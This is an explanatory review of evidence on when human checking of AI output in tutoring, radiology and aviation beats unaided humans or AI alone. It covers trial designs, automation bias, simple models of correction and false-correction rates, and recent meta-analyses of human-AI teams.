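# When human oversight of AI tools improves on unsupervised human work: evidence from medicine, aviation and education

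## What is compared with what, and what counts as an outcome

Human oversight of AI means that a person supervises an AI system and has the authority to change what it does or the results, roughly as defined in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026). *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial of a simple example in five UK secondary schools. When a pupil got a maths question wrong on a learning platform, a chat window opened and an AI model drafted a message to the pupil. The draft went first to a human tutor, who could send it unchanged, edit it or write a different message.

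Whether the tutor's checking helps depends on what would have happened without it. The tutor could have written the messages without AI, or the AI's drafts could have gone straight to the pupil. People on opposite sides of arguments about human oversight often have different alternatives in mind.

### The three arms

A full comparison would have three groups of chats, called arms, running side by side. In the unaided-human arm, tutors write everything themselves and nobody checks their work. In the supervised-AI arm, the AI drafts each message and a tutor can approve, change or reject it before the pupil sees it. In the AI-alone arm, pupils get the AI's drafts as they are.

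An invented example shows why all three arms matter. Suppose that 60 pupils in 100 master a topic with an unaided tutor, 70 with supervised AI and 75 with AI alone. Giving the tutor the tool adds ten pupils, which *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls augmentation. The paper reserves the word synergy for a combination that beats both the human alone and the AI alone. There is no synergy here, because five fewer pupils master the topic when tutors edit the AI's work than when the AI works alone. If the figure for AI alone were 50, augmentation would still be ten pupils, but there would also be synergy, and the tutors' supervision would add twenty pupils. A school that ran only the first two arms could not tell these situations apart.

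Let H, S and A be the average scores of the unaided human, the supervised AI and the AI alone. Augmentation means S > H, and synergy means S > max(H, A). The contribution of supervision is S − A, which cannot be estimated from data on H.

Augmentation is still worth measuring because, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, and then the practical choice is between a person with the tool and a person without it. But most people who praise human-AI teams assume that the team does better than the person or the AI alone, since otherwise one would use the better of the two.

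Many trials have no AI-alone arm. In the tutoring trial, for example, a tutor reviewed every draft, so the trial compares supervised AI with human tutors and doesn't show how well the drafts would have worked without review. Counting the tutors' edits doesn't show this either, because an edit can improve a message or make it worse, and many edits probably make no difference to the pupil.

A study can partly work around a missing arm. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) shows how, using judges who decide whether to demand cash bail. Software computes a recommendation in every case, and chance determines whether the judge sees it. When a judge demands bail, nobody finds out how the defendant would have behaved if released without it, so nobody can count the needless demands. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Because chance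 determines which judges see the recommendation, about the same share of defendants in both groups would have behaved well if released without bail. That share is unknown, but it cancels out when one subtracts one group's error rate from the other's, so judges with and without the recommendation can still be compared.

Some unknown outcomes still affect the comparison when the software decides alone. If the software would have released someone the judge did not, the analyst can only report a range from the best case to the worst. Clinics face a similar difficulty when only the patients a doctor sends for a biopsy get a definite diagnosis.

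The unaided arm also needs checking, because it may not consist of people working alone. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, advises makers of software that marks suspicious spots on scans to compare doctors using the software with doctors reading in the ordinary way. For some of these products, though, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) also accepts a comparison with two clinicians who both read the scan. Two readers are usually harder to beat than one, and they are not an unaided human in the sense above, since each checks the other.

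### Who checks whom

Oversight can mean at least three ways of dividing work between people and AI tools, which differ in whose mistakes can be caught.

In draft approval, the AI produces the work and a person reviews it before release, as in the tutoring case. The reviewer can catch the AI's errors but can also introduce new ones that nobody catches. For example, if a tutor rewrites a correct explanation into a wrong one, the pupil gets the wrong one.

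It also matters what happens when the reviewer does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human who acts as a gate, without whose approval no output takes effect, from one who acts as a switch, able to step in while the system otherwise runs by itself. When a tutor has six chats open at once, pupils wait if she is a gate, but unread drafts go out if she is a switch. A supervisor who only reads the logs at the end of the week may improve next week's messages, but pupils have already read this week's, so for those messages they had AI alone.

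When the AI only advises, the person does the job and may use or ignore its suggestions, as when a radiologist reads a scan with the software's marks visible throughout (the FDA calls this concurrent reading). This can correct both her errors and the software's. A mark can draw her attention to a tumour she would have missed, and she can dismiss a mark on a harmless blood vessel. Nobody checks her final decision, so the result depends on whether she can tell which of the two is wrong when they disagree. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the pooled evidence is mostly about people who decide this way.

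The third arrangement is the safety net, in which the AI checks the person. *Safety nets*, a page from skeyes, Belgium's air traffic control provider, describes systems that warn a controller of developing dangers, such as a conflict between two aircraft. The software can catch something the controller overlooks, and the controller can dismiss a false alarm. The arrangement fails when both miss a danger. Calling this human oversight of AI is a bit of a stretch, since the software monitors the person, but the person still decides how to respond to each warning.

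Some medical software belongs here too. With software the FDA calls a second reader, the clinician completes an ordinary reading before seeing the software's marks. The order determines whether she has a view of her own to compare with the software's output. Baum and Laux argue more generally that a person's value as an independent check often depends on whether she forms her judgment independently of the system or through it. A tutor who sees the draft before thinking about the pupil's mistake is less able to notice what the draft leaves out.

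### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, stress that people may favour the system's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act calls for human overseers to stay alert to this tendency.

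Relying too much on an automated aid produces two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, as when a tutor overlooks a pupil's misunderstanding that the AI's draft never mentions. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong instruction although other information contradicts it, as when a tutor sends the draft's wrong solution with the right answer visible on the screen.

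*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that separates omission errors from commission errors. Students at a computer kept a symbol on a moving target, roughly as a pilot tracks a course, while watching a map and four gauges. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. On six occasions an event occurred without a prompt from the aid, and students who missed it made an omission error. On six others the aid recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted, and students who followed the recommendation made a commission error.

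Omission and commission errors need different controls. People without an aid also miss events on the gauges, so a miss counts as evidence of automation bias only if people with the aid miss more of the same events. Commission errors can't occur without an aid to follow, so there is no unaided rate to compare them with.

### What counts as doing better

Task accuracy is how well the job was done while the tool was in use. In the simulated cockpit, it is the number of events a student responded to correctly. In radiology, it is usually reported as two figures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the reader calls negative. A tool can easily raise one and lower the other. For example, a doctor who treats every mark as a tumour will miss few tumours but wrongly call many healthy people positive.

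A downstream outcome is what later happens to the person served, such as whether a scanned patient recovers or is alive five years later. Better task accuracy can contribute to a better outcome but doesn't guarantee it. The extra growths that a doctor finds with the software may be ones that would never have caused harm, or the hospital may have no earlier treatment to offer. Accuracy measured in a test may also not hold in the clinic. Test collections often contain far more diseased cases than doctors see on a normal working day, and the FDA warns that this is likely to change how the people reading the scans perform.

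A learning outcome is what a learner can do later without help, including applying what they learned to new problems, which psychologists call transfer. A pupil who gets a question right just after a tutor has talked her through it is showing performance under guidance. The learning outcome is whether she can solve the next topic's first question by herself. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, make the same distinction between performance, measured while someone is still acquiring a skill, and learning, measured by long-term retention or transfer.

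In *Common Principles in Three Paradigms Suggest New Concepts for Training*, Schmidt and Bjork (1992) argued from experiments on movement and verbal memory that conditions which maximise performance during training can harm it in the long run. An AI tool might create such conditions by supplying the next step of every problem, which would raise a pupil's marks now but remove the chance to practise finding that step.

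The same worry applies to people who already have the skill. If a pilot's manual flying gets worse through years of reliance on the autopilot, this deskilling will not show up in any measurement taken with the autopilot on. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) caution in *AutoAnalysis* that their pooled figures measure performance on the task and do not show what happens to learning or skill retention.

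### How to read the numbers

Randomisation assigns participants or cases to the arms of a trial by chance, so that apart from the treatment, the arms differ only by luck. What the experimenter randomises affects what the trial can detect. The LearnLM Team first randomised pupils to tutoring or written hints, and then randomised each tutored pupil's chats to a human tutor or supervised AI. The same pupil therefore had both kinds of chat, which cancels out differences between pupils but means the trial can't isolate the effect of months with only one kind. In radiology, the same doctors often read the same scans with and without the software, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks between readings so that the doctors don't remember the cases.

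Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups, such as schools or clinics, at random. This keeps a teacher from carrying habits learnt from the tool into lessons meant to be taught without it. However, it makes estimates less precise, because pupils in the same school resemble each other. With m pupils per school and a correlation ρ between schoolmates, the effective number of pupils is the actual number divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten schools of 100 pupils and a correlation of 0.05, the divisor is 5.95, so the thousand pupils provide about as much information as 168 unrelated ones.

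Every estimate has a margin of uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repetitions of the trial. A 95% credible interval comes from Bayesian statistics, which updates a stated prior assumption with the data. Given that assumption and the statistical model, the interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. If either kind of interval for a difference includes zero, there may be no difference.

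A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is not much worse than the old one, which may be enough if the new method saves staff time. The researchers decide beforehand the largest loss they would tolerate, say 5 percentage points, and the new method passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies above −5. A result of −1 passes with an interval from −4 to +2 but fails with an interval from −7 to +5, because the loss could then be larger than 5 points. Neither result is a significant difference, but when a trial is too small to detect a difference, not finding one is weak evidence that the methods perform similarly.

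An odds ratio compares odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A value of 1 means no difference. If success rises from 60% to 70%, the odds go from 1.5 to 2.33 and the odds ratio is 1.56, although success has become only 1.17 times as likely. Readers who mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of probabilities will overestimate the effect, especially when the outcome is common.

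Hedges' g puts results measured on different scales onto a common scale. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction because the uncorrected figure tends to be too high in small samples. If one class averages 65 on a test, another averages 60 and the standard deviation is 10, g is just under 0.5, which by convention is a medium-sized effect. To measure synergy, Vaccaro and colleagues subtract the score of the human or AI alone, whichever was better, from the combination's score, so a negative g means the combination did worse. They also warn that equal values of g for speed, accuracy and creative quality aren't equivalent for practical decisions. Most patients, for example, would care more about a g of 0.5 if it meant fewer missed tumours than if it meant faster reports.

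## When checking should help, in theory

Whether a reviewer's checking helps depends on how many of the AI's drafts are wrong, how often she corrects them, and how often she introduces errors into drafts that were right.

### The arithmetic of draft approval

Suppose every draft is simply right or wrong. Let a be the share the AI gets right and h the share an unaided human would get right on the same tasks. The correction rate c is the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer puts right, and the false-correction rate f is the share of right drafts that she makes wrong. After her review, the right outputs are the right drafts she didn't spoil plus the wrong drafts she fixed:

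S = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c

Supervised AI beats the unaided human when S > h. Subtracting a gives the contribution of supervision:

S − a = (1 − a)c − af

So supervised AI beats AI alone only when (1 − a)c > af, which is the same as f < c(1 − a)/a.

In an invented example, an AI gets 90% of tasks right and an unaided human gets 80%. A reviewer checks the AI's drafts, fixing 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling 5% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 tasks, the AI gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The reviewer fixes 30 drafts and spoils 45, which leaves 885 right. That is 85 more than the unaided human would get right, but 15 fewer than the AI would without review. If the reviewer spoils only 2% of the right drafts, she spoils 18 and ends with 912 right, which is more than either the human or the AI alone. Review breaks even with the AI alone when she spoils 30 of the 900 right drafts, or about 3.3%.

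It is much easier to beat the unaided human. This reviewer could spoil 14% of the correct drafts before her results fell to 80%, and if she approved every draft unread, she would still score 90%. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* similarly points out that when the AI is more accurate than the person, always following its advice is enough to improve on unaided work. Augmentation alone is therefore not evidence that the checking works.

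If the AI improves to 98% accuracy while the reviewer stays the same, only 20 drafts in 1,000 are wrong, and at c = 0.30 she fixes 6 of them. To improve the overall result, she must spoil fewer than 6 of the 980 right drafts, so f must be below about 0.6%. At her better rate of 2%, she spoils about 20, and even fixing every wrong draft would barely make up for that.

| AI accuracy (a) | False-correction rate (f) | Supervised accuracy (S) | Against unaided human (0.80) | Against AI alone |
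|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.885 | +0.085 | −0.015 |
| 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.912 | +0.112 | +0.012 |
| 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.937 | +0.137 | −0.043 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.966 | +0.166 | −0.014 |

If a hospital compared its supervised AI only with unaided doctors, it would see a larger advantage with each better model, even as human checking worsened the AI's results by a growing amount.

The formula treats c as given, but c must depend partly on the reviewer's own skill. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) assume that a worker who detects an error redoes the task from scratch and succeeds as often as she would have unaided. Then c is her detection rate times h, and our reviewer needs to detect 37.5% of the errors to reach c = 0.30. Their model has no false corrections, so checking cannot lower accuracy below that of the AI alone. Leaving out false corrections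 seems reasonable when a check gives a definite answer, as when a tutor substitutes a solution back into the equation, but less plausible when a reviewer has to judge a faint shadow on a scan.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when using the AI. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. They infer from these figures that the clinician detected about 9% of the AI's errors. But the clinician using the AI matched the experts on only one more patient than the AI alone, a difference that could come from one correction or from four corrections and three false corrections.

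Overall accuracy isn't enough to estimate c and f separately, so a study has to record, for each case, whether the AI was right and what the person then did. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) proposes computing human accuracy separately on the items the AI got right and the items it got wrong. With assistance, people may agree with the AI more often and catch fewer of its mistakes, which raises the first figure and lowers the second but can leave overall accuracy unchanged.

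### Unequal harm and the cost of checking

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose the wrong drafts are missed tumours and the reviewer's false corrections are false alarms for healthy people. In the first example, she finds 30 tumours and raises 45 false alarms. Accuracy drops, but her checking still reduces total harm if a missed tumour does more than one and a half times as much harm as a false alarm. Checking may also raise accuracy but make patients worse off, for example when a reviewer fixes many clumsy phrases but occasionally deletes a necessary drug warning.

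Checking also takes time. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models it as a search. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find one, so each further minute adds less to that chance than the one before. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, while a missed error later takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time. Checking is then worth the time only if the AI's error rate is above 5/(600 − 10), about 0.85%.

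Above that threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate. A reviewer should check for about 12 minutes if the AI is wrong 10% of the time, which will find 92% of the errors, and for about 4 minutes if it is wrong 2% of the time, which will find 58%. Holding c constant when the AI improved to 98% was therefore generous, because a sensible reviewer would spend less time checking. At either error rate, about 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. A better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate, until its error rate drops below the threshold and checking stops. Lijo assumes that repairs always succeed and that reviewers never spoil a correct draft, so these figures are optimistic.

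A reviewer who misjudges the AI's error rate wastes time, and underestimating the rate wastes more than overestimating it. If she believes the error rate is 1% when it is really 10%, she checks for less than a minute. She appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but the extra errors leave everyone 33.5 minutes worse off overall. Overestimating the error rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes. A reviewer also has to check many drafts before she can justify stopping. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, she would need to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

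A worker who knows the AI's error rate may still check too little, because the effort is hers and most of the harm from errors falls on others. In an example with Huang and colleagues' illustrative values, a worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand and values a success 14 units above a failure. Suppose that doing a task by hand takes 1 unit of effort and that she is so bad at spotting the AI's errors that checking isn't worth the effort. If the AI is right 65% of the time, using it would lose her 1.4 units in successes and save 1 unit of effort, so she works by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss shrinks to 0.7 units and she hands the task over. Accuracy then drops from 75% to 70% because the AI got better, even though she has no automation bias. Workers who are good at checking gain from the same AI, and in the model more workers check when an employer can observe the checking and pay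 for it.

### Errors that human and AI share

A person who is right less often than the AI can still be right in many of the cases the AI gets wrong, if their errors are independent. If the 90% AI and the 80% human from the earlier example made the same 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses, the human would be right in 80 of the 100 cases the AI got wrong. But she would also be wrong in 180 of the 900 cases it got right, so the AI would be right in 180 of their 260 disagreements.

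If she always goes with her own opinion, she ends up back at 800, the same as without the AI. She has to choose when to overrule it. If she does so in 30 of the 80 cases where she is right and in only 18 of the 180 where she is wrong, she gets the 912 from the earlier example. To do that, she has to be surer of herself when she is right than when she is wrong.

The number of cases falls below 80 if the human and the AI find the same patients difficult. She might be right about only 30 of the AI's 100 errors. Her correction rate then can't exceed 0.30 if she relies on her own opinion, however well she chooses when to disagree.

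In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) worked out how much independence is needed. They asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same photographs. A statistical model then combined the answers of two humans, two networks, or one of each. Complementarity here means that the mixed pair beats both other pairs. This differs from synergy because the mixed pair has to beat two people, not just one.

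In their model, each human or network has a score for every label, and the score tends to be higher for the true one. Let d be how far the true label's score stands out, measured in standard deviations, and let ρ be the correlation between the scores of the two members of a pair. The accuracy of a pair rises with a quantity r. For a mixed pair,

r² = (d_H² + d_M² − 2ρ·d_H·d_M) / (1 − ρ²)

where H is the human and M the machine. For two equally good members of the same kind, this reduces to r² = 2d²/(1 + ρ). Two people who always make the same mistakes (ρ = 1) are no better than one, and r improves as ρ falls.

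Scores correlated at about 0.4 between a human and a network, and at about 0.7 between two humans or two networks. The lower correlation gives the mixed pair its advantage, which disappears if one member is much weaker than the other. The paper's own predictions use correlations of 0.33 for mixed pairs, 0.62 for humans and 0.71 for networks. With those values in the formula, the mixed pair does best only if the network's d is between roughly 0.8 and 1.4 times the human's. Outside that range, adding a second member of the stronger kind works better. If human and network scores were uncorrelated, the range would widen to between about 0.5 and 2.4.

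On the most distorted photographs, mixed pairs were right 67.4% of the time when the model used only their answers, and 74.8% of the time when it also used each member's confidence.

These results show what combining human and machine judgments can achieve in principle, but a human reviewer will usually achieve less. The participants judged every photograph without seeing a network's answer, which kept their errors separate from the network's. The model had also learned from photographs with known labels how much weight to give each source. A tutor who opens a draft has neither advantage. Newer AI systems may also err less independently of people than those networks did. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that current models do not naturally meet the conditions on error correlation in a range of forecasting tests, and that prompting them to make different mistakes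 from people helped little.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a person who combines her own judgment with an AI's but forgets that the two are partly based on the same evidence. For example, a doctor sees a shadow on an X-ray, the software flags the same shadow, and she treats the flag as a second opinion. If she already has less than half of the AI's information, even a weak AI improves her decisions. Above one half, a weak AI makes them worse, because she counts the shared evidence twice and gets little new evidence.

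In one example, λ is 0.67 and what the doctor knows about the patient is as informative as the general knowledge she starts with. The AI makes her decisions worse if its information is less than about 0.68 times as precise as hers. Between that level and about 1.1 times, the doctor with the AI does better than either alone. Above that, the AI does better without her. If λ is above 0.75, the combination is never the best choice.

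In this model, a perfectly rational doctor would always add something, because she would know which part of the AI's output was new to her. The case for removing the human therefore rests entirely on doctors misusing the AI, which training or a better display might partly fix. Independent evidence can be very valuable. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand, where a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease, but flags from both mean an 83% chance.

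### Bainbridge's ironies

All of this assumes that the checker's abilities are fixed. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation weakens them. The paper is about industrial plants and flight decks, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who mostly monitors the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge, citing experiments on vigilance, says that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this either, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

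Bainbridge calls checking a computer's decisions "an impossible task" when the computer is used because it makes better decisions than the operator. If the operator can't work out the right decision herself, or can't do it fast enough, she has little basis for judging the computer's.

Taking over is also hard, because physical skills get worse without practice and an operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. She also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it, and an emergency may not leave that much time. Emergencies also call for more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of people who had once run them manually, which the next generation would not have. The most reliable systems might therefore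 need the most spending on training.

In terms of the formula, Bainbridge predicts that c falls as a rises, because errors become too rare to hold anyone's attention, and that h falls over the years through disuse, which lowers c further. Supervisors should also cope worse when they have to take over suddenly, and worst if they never learned to do the job by hand. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) applies the point about rare errors to AI, noting that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. It also cites a result by Bastani and Cachon that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI gets more accurate.

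The argument is weaker in some settings. Bainbridge concedes that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice, and that people who aren't short of time can be impressive problem solvers. A doctor reviewing a report at her desk has more time to solve a problem than a pilot whose autopilot has just disconnected. The half-hour limit also comes from vigilance experiments in which people watched for rare signals. A tutor has to make a decision about every draft, so those experiments don't show that she will approve drafts carelessly, although she might.

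Automation can also free up attention. Bainbridge cites a simulator study by Ephrath and Young in which overall control was better with an autopilot in the complex cockpit environment, though manual control was better when there was only one thing to control. In another study, pilots with an autopilot reported planning further ahead when the aircraft itself had an emergency, presumably because they didn't have to fly it at the same time.

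The "impossible task" can sometimes be done, because a checker can help without being better than the AI overall. She needs to be right about some of the cases it gets wrong and to know when to leave the others alone. This is easier if she has information the AI lacks, or if an answer is easier to check than to produce. Bainbridge's objection applies most strongly when neither is true and she has to keep up with the machine in real time.

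## What pooled experiments show

The formula for draft approval gives the conditions under which a checker helps, but not how often people meet them in practice. Hundreds of experiments bear on that question. A meta-analysis averages their results, giving more weight to the more precise ones, and then identifies features of the experiments, called moderators, that go with larger or smaller effects.

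### The average effect

In their 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. They contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many tested several versions of a tool or scored performance in several ways. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

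Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, warn that these averages mostly describe experiments from before today's large language models, often with simple software that sorts things into categories. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro and colleagues, October 2026) partly answers this objection. It covers only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and shares almost no studies with the earlier paper. Across 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, with g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). In the 171 effect sizes from comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the two working alone, with g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

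Since every study in the newer paper used generative AI, the paper can't show whether generative AI works better with people than other kinds of AI do. Comparing the two papers doesn't answer the question either, because their confidence intervals overlap and they had different rules for including studies. The 2024 paper required an AI-alone arm, and the 2026 paper didn't. In the 2024 data, the average effect relative to the better partner rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to +0.11 for those from 2023, which Vaccaro and colleagues cautiously described as possible progress. The average of −0.35 in the newer studies gives no reason to think the rise continued.

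In the 2024 data, people working with an AI did somewhat better on average than the AI alone (g = 0.30), although the interval, from −0.03 to 0.62, includes zero. These results don't support the conclusion that people usually make an AI's results worse. The average combines two very different groups of experiments.

| 2024 experiments | Effect sizes | Against unaided human | Against AI alone | Against the better of the two |
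|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | 0.64 | 0.30 | −0.23 |
| AI better alone | 249 | 0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.40 | 2.20 | 0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | 0.65 | 0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.52 | 1.07 | 0.19 |

### Who is better alone

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, in which people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people who saw the AI's prediction before answering 69%. Seeing the predictions raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but accepting every prediction would have raised it by another 4.

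Cabrera and colleagues used the same set-up for identifying birds in photographs, again with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People alone scored 81%, and people with the AI scored 90%.

In both tasks, the AI was wrong 27 times in 100. To reach 90% accuracy on the birds, people must have corrected at least 17 of those 27 errors (63%). On the hotel reviews, they must have changed at least 4 of the AI's 73 right answers to wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors.

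Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at deciding when to trust it. The bird result fits this, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people who know birds well more often know the right answer when the AI is wrong.

Across the 2024 experiments, the human-AI combination beat the better partner by 0.46 when the human was better and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. The gain is probably slightly smaller than 0.46. When the human is the better partner, the gain over the unaided human and the gain over the better partner are the same quantity, but the table gives 0.40 for the first and 0.46 for the second because each column comes from its own statistical model. When Vaccaro and colleagues analysed only the experiments in which the human was better, both figures were 0.39.

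*AutoAnalysis* supports only part of this pattern. People gained more from AI when the AI was the stronger partner (p = 0.007, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were none). This is unsurprising, since anyone who mostly follows a better adviser will improve. But when the human was stronger, Vaccaro and colleagues did not find that people using AI outperformed unaided people by a similarly wide margin. That comparison produced the encouraging 2024 figure, so it is now less clear than in 2024 that a skilled person gains much from a weaker AI.

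### Decisions and drafts

Vaccaro and colleagues call a task a decision if people choose between given options or name a number, and creation if they produce something open-ended, such as a text or picture. Diagnosing a patient from a list of diseases is a decision, while writing a message to a pupil is creation. In the 2024 data, people working with AI did clearly worse on decision tasks than the better of the two alone, and slightly better on creation tasks. The gain on creation tasks could be zero, since its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant (p = 0.006).

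One explanation Vaccaro and colleagues offer is that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that an AI can do while the person supplies the ideas. Another possible explanation is that creation tasks did better partly because the people in these experiments were better at them than the AI. In the table, people with AI beat the AI alone by 1.07 on creation tasks but beat unaided people by only 0.52, so people alone probably did better than the AI alone in most of the experiments. In *AutoAnalysis*, which covers newer systems, people and AI performed about equally well on creation tasks, but the AI did much better on decision tasks. The extra help people got from a stronger AI also came mostly in decision tasks.

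One of the few creation experiments in the 2024 data is a clear case of draft approval. Lai and colleagues let people edit AI-written summaries of online posts. On a seven-point quality scale, the AI's drafts scored 4.7, the edited versions 5.5, and summaries people wrote from scratch 5.8. Editing improved the drafts but still produced worse summaries than writing from scratch, though it may have been quicker.

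People and AI can also divide the work in advance. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 paper did this, including Lai's. In another of the three, by Hemmer and colleagues, an AI classified the images on which it expected to be more reliable than a person and passed the rest to people. Together they were right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In *AutoAnalysis*, dividing the work was associated with larger gains over unaided people (p = 0.005) and better results relative to whichever of the two did better alone (p = 0.031). However, if the AI hands over only the cases it is unsure about, nobody checks the ones where it is confident and wrong. This may use people's time efficiently, but it is weaker oversight than reviewing everything.

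### Explanations and expertise

In the 2024 data, having the AI explain its answers made no significant difference to how well the human and AI did together. Compared with the better of the two working alone, their average effect was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Showing people the AI's confidence level made no significant difference either.

*AutoAnalysis* found that working with an AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). Generative AI may explain itself better than older systems did. But explanations could also persuade people to accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. That would raise their scores whenever the AI was better at the task than they were, without helping them catch its errors. A pooled average can't distinguish between these possibilities.

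The findings on expertise are thin. In the 2024 paper, the average result compared with the better partner was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts. *AutoAnalysis* reports that crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, benefited less from AI than other participants (p < 0.001). This is only a rough guide to expertise, because the other participants can include students as well as professionals, and crowdworkers may have less reason to try hard. Neither paper shows that a doctor is a better checker than a layperson. If the 2024 pattern holds, her value as a checker depends on how good she is compared with the particular tool she is using.

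All the moderator results in *AutoAnalysis* are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests, so a few differences may be flukes. They also tested one feature at a time, so other differences may be due to something else the experiments had in common. For example, if the tools that gave explanations were also the newest ones, an improvement due to better models would look like an effect of explanations.

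### How AI agents found and coded the studies

AI agents did nearly all the work of *AutoAnalysis*. In June 2026 the team collected 1,759 initial records from two research databases and twelve earlier reviews. For every paper that met the criteria, an agent then looked up its references and the papers that cited it, and repeated the search for each newly accepted paper. This produced 15,495 records. One agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403, and another read the full texts and kept 420. An agent then recorded the averages, standard deviations and numbers of participants, and coded features such as the type of task.

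The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. They also had an AI model from a different company check 30 papers at each stage. Its decisions matched 90% of those on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts. The full-text mismatches arose because it couldn't open the papers. It found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

These checks are encouraging but small. Finding no errors in 30 papers is compatible with errors in nearly 10% of all papers. The checks also reveal little about missed studies. The screening agent rejected about 13,000 records, and a random sample of 30 records would include only about 25 rejected ones. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may make similar mistakes. AI alone in effect produced most entries in the dataset, and people inspected only a sample. The main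 results resemble those of 2024, when researchers did the work by hand, which is somewhat reassuring because random copying errors would be unlikely to reproduce the same pattern.

### Missing studies and missing arms

If researchers publish successes but not failures, a meta-analysis will overestimate the benefit. One way to check for this is to compare small experiments with large ones. Small experiments are imprecise, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If they fall mostly on the side of larger benefits, some small studies with disappointing results may have gone unpublished.

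Both papers found this warning sign for the gain over unaided people, so the true averages may be lower than 0.64 and 0.53. *AutoAnalysis* also used a second method, which estimates how many studies are missing, and found none. Vaccaro and colleagues say this doesn't resolve the concern, since small experiments may also differ from large ones in other ways.

Neither paper found significant signs of publication bias in the comparison with the better partner. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that such a bias would probably favour studies in which people and AI did well together, so it is unlikely to explain an average loss. Leaving out the 8 experiments with extreme results from the 54 in the newer comparison shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20 but doesn't remove it.

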